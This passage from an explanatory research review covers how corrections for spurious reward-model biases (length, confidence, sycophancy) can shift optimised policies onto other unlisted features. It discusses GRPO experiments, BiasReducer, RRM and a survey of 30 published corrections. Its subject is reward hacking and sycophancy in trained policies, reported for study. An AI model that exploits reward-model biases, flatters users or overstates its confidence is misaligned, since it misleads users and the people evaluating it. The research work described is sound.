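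The proof shows that a benchmark with a fixed set of responses gives the same result in all four cases, even if it includes the true quality of every response. It can't identify which correction succeeded, because that depends on which features occur together in the starting model's responses. Developers can in principle avoid this problem by testing on responses sampled from the starting model and weighting each one by e^(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would do. But the estimate is unreliable if the optimised policy mostly produces responses that were rare in the sample.

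### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

The paper also tests a length penalty in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a relative of PPO, using a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting. The table compares the 0-point and 8-point settings. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions, and the AUC measures how well a policy's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

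| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Neither accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU nor sycophancy changed by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both. Confidence may have risen because reward models give hedged answers lower scores. Hedges also add words, so the penalty discourages them too.

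This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing a bias, because the researchers did not base the size of the penalty on how much the reward model favoured length. Other recent Skywork models showed almost no preference for longer answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 8 points per 100 tokens from the scores of such a model would create a large bias against longer answers.

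It is also unclear whether confidence replaced length. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Short answers could be less accurate for other reasons, such as leaving less room for reasoning. To check, researchers could repeat the training after also removing the reward model's preference for confidence. If accuracy stayed low, that preference wasn't responsible for the drop.

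### A correction that passed the wrong test

Huang and colleagues' correction for length is a clearer example of a fault that the usual check misses. It fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts that curve from the scores. This nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length when responses were pooled across prompts, but not the correlation among responses to the same prompt. Within AlpacaEval prompts, all four recent reward models ended up penalising length, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school maths problems, all five models ended up favouring length, and the correlation was stronger than before for the four recent ones.

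A likely reason is that the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. If some questions have longer, higher-scoring answers than others, the curve rises with length even when the reward model doesn't prefer longer answers to a given question. Subtracting the curve then penalises longer answers. On maths, harder problems may have longer, lower-scoring answers, in which case subtracting the curve would reward length. The batch correlation that Ye and colleagues penalise could have the same problem if batches contain answers to different prompts.

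When the researchers used the corrected reward models for best-of-N selection, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others. Accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 percentage points in one case. The null-space projection from *One Bias After Another* did better, improving results for four of the five reward models, though the two papers share three authors.

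### The link between length and sycophancy

A length correction could also affect sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. When the researchers asked the models for a simple verdict instead, the verdicts had no reliable association with length.

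Telling people they were wrong may take more explanation than agreeing with them, so a reward for brevity could make agreement more common. But the difference in length is only about 20 words, and the length penalty in the GRPO experiment did not significantly increase sycophancy. So the study shows that length and sycophancy are linked in what models write, but not that correcting length makes policies more sycophantic.

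### Correcting several features together

One response is to correct several features at once. In the example with length and formatting, ties that varied in both features reduced the weight on each. Ye and colleagues' loss can also include any number of listed features. But however long the list is, the model can still shift to relying on a feature that nobody listed.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) chooses from a list of possible corrections for each new dataset. It changes only the weights of the reward model's final layer. For each feature on the list, the edit has the same effect on the scores as the null-space projection described earlier, with a strength λ in place of α. The method differs mainly in how it finds the directions and chooses the edits. It learns the directions from natural differences between responses and from controlled rewrites, while a separate part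 of the model absorbs changes that all the rewrites share. For each feature, it picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering validation accuracy by more than a set amount. The team overlaps with DynaCF's, but the two first authors are different people named Liu.

Given a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly the reward varies with each one and how much that feature's edit would change the scores. It doesn't need data on which responses people preferred. One version applies only the top edit, and another combines several.

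Combining edits raised five reward models' average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%, while a single edit raised it to 58.7%. On a set of Chatbot Arena votes where style conflicts with the human preference, the combined edits raised accuracy by 18 points, but only to about 51%. As with DynaCF, much of the gain came from the models no longer preferring the wrong answer.

The researchers also used one edited reward model to select answers and to train two policies with GRPO. These are more relevant tests than accuracy on stored pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that the edits reduced unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy while quality stayed about the same. But length and sycophancy were among the features the edits targeted, and the judge did not assess confidence, which rose under the length penalty.

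### Better data without a list

Changing the training data can avoid the need to list spurious features in advance. A method called RRM pairs each prompt with responses written for other prompts and labels those pairs by rule, for instance by making the unrelated response lose. Such pairs vary many features at once, much as Singhal and colleagues' random pairs did. In the BiasReducer experiments, further training with RRM raised average accuracy by 4 to 5 points on each of the three benchmarks. RRM was applied without specifying which features the benchmarks would test, so this result is better evidence about unlisted features than most corrections offer. The comparison didn't include policies trained with RRM.

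More targeted data helped less on the hard pairs. Adding pairs in which researchers had deliberately changed a listed feature raised accuracy on the hard pairs by only 2 points, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of one reward model. Developers can also overcorrect, which may be why some recent reward models penalise long correct solutions. Researchers have at least tested length balancing by training a policy, which is a harder test, and it worked better on Stack than on RLCD. Counterexamples often changed which of two competing features a model relied on, but with only two features in each test, the model had few alternatives.

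The table summarises how far each approach has faced the two tests that matter for substitution.

| Correction | Tested on features it did not target | Tested on an optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tie training | No | Only on choices between hotels, after DPO |
| Ye and colleagues' loss | Indirectly, through accuracy on unfamiliar data | Yes, for use of shortcuts |
| DynaCF | Indirectly, through general benchmarks | No |
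| BiasReducer | Indirectly, through bias benchmarks | Yes, for quality, verbosity and sycophancy |
| RRM, in the BiasReducer comparison | Yes, since it uses no list | No |

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out the substitution of one spurious feature for another. Twelve reported better results from an optimised policy but did not track a stated set of other spurious features. Thirteen did not measure whether the policy's true quality improved. In the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting.

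The paper recommends using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two different starting models. Developers would then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy before and after the correction. This can only rule out substitution among the measured features. Researchers have already trained policies with the original rewards and with the rewards edited by BiasReducer, so most of the work for that method is done. Measuring those policies' stated confidence and factual accuracy would show whether the edits avoid the problems that the length penalty caused.
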